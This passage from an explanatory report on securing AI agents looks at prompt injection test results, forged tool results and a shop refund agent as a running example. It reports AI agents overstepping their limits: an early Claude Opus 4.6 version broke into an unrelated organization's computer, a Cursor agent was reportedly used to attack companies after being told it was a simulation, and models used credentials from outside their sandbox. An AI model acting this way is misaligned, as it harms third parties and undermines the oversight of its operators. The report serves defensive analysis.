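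Training on the order of authority could teach a model to treat an identity result in a user's message as the user's claim, as well as making it less likely to obey untrusted commands. That would help against the stranger, but the shop could not be sure it worked for every wording he might try.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including some that relied on training. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who can study it and try again.

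Model developers have responded by automating the search for attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to be informative. OpenAI trained a separate model to find new attacks and used it to make its other models more robust. This lets the attacks used in training change as the models improve, but the automated attacker may still miss attacks that a person will try later.

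### What the late-2026 figures measure

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Anthropic's prompt injection tests of Claude Opus 5, including one from the security company Gray Swan. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, repeats figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety update published on October 7. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports prompt injection results from Gray Swan's own public tracker. The table converts Cross's figures from the share of attacks resisted to the share that succeeded.

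| Model | Test | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injection | 0.01% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% | Cross |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker, within 15 attacks | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker, within 15 attacks | 94.3% | iAfrica |

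The tests differ, so the rows don't form a ranking. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also describes a gap between direct and indirect injection, with low failure rates for attacks typed into a chat and higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools and external content.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

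None of these headline figures measures forged tool results separately. They count how often a model carries out an attacker's instruction, and the stranger's false identity result contains no instruction, so a model could resist every attack in the table and still pay him. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. That is closer to a fake execution context, but it still concerns instructions. OpenAI's October update lists an evaluation named "Broken Search Tool", which suggests a tool that fails rather than one that returns forged results.

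Low success rates are also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying by opening a new chat after each failure. As a crude model, suppose every attempt against Opus 5 has the same independent chance of success. A rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts would mean about 0.13% per attempt, and an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 74% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since some situations may resist every attack, so 74% is probably too high. Still, Anthropic wrote about the earlier Opus 4.5 that a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

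### When the agent takes the shop for a test

The stranger could instead tell the agent that it is connected to a test copy of the shop and that no money will move. A similar claim may already have worked on a real agent. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), hackers convinced a Cursor coding agent in August that a break-in was only a simulation, then used the agent to attack seven companies. Mediasat's account is a single second-hand sentence and doesn't show whether the agent would have refused without the claim.

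An agent can believe a system is real and still treat it as a permitted target. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes the incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its assigned hacking task impossible and tried eight times to leave it, but the environment had no way to exit. It then found a computer belonging to an unrelated organization and broke in. When Anthropic later questioned the model, it answered 79% of the time that the computer was built for the exercise and 21% of the time that it was a real machine that was still part of the exercise. It never answered that the organization was probably unrelated.

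Telling the refund agent that the shop is real would therefore not be enough, because the agent could still assume it had permission. The hacking exercise needed a working exit and a network that could not reach other organizations.

Newer models may more often raise the possibility that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often expressed suspicion of being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

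Mythos 5.2 was more suspicious than Mythos 5 but escaped less often in testing. Anthropic ran over 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But its suspicion may have improved its behavior, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behavior harder to predict.

The shop can separate tests from real business so that its safeguards work whether or not the agent thinks it is in a test. Agents in tests get credentials that the live payment service rejects, and the live service applies the same identity check to every request. An agent that thinks it is practicing could still issue many small refunds to customers who have passed the check, so the limits on individual and total refunds remain useful.

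The table compares the measures against four failures. An invented call is either a report of a call that never ran or an attempt to call a tool the agent was never given.

| Measure | Forged result | False content from a real tool | Invented call | Real environment taken for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History on the server, results matched to calls | Keeps it out of the place for tool results, but not out of typed messages | No protection | Provides a record that can expose a false report | No protection |
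| Validation of tool names | No protection | No protection | Blocks tools the agent was not given, but not false reports | Blocks only tools the agent was not given |
| Signed receipts | Prevent the action if the service requires a receipt | No protection, because the receipt is valid | Expose a report with no receipt | No protection |
| Independent check before the action | Prevents the action if the attacker can't control the check | Prevents the action if the check doesn't use the same tool | Prevents an action that relies on a false report | Prevents the action if the live service runs the check |
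| Permissions and data-flow limits | Limit the damage; CaMeL also stops text from data sources from posing as a tool's value | Limit the damage | Block actions outside the agent's permissions | Limit the damage whatever the agent believes |
| Training on the order of authority | Reduces obedience to commands, with less clear effects on false reports | Reduces obedience to commands, but does not make the content true | Little direct protection | Uncertain |
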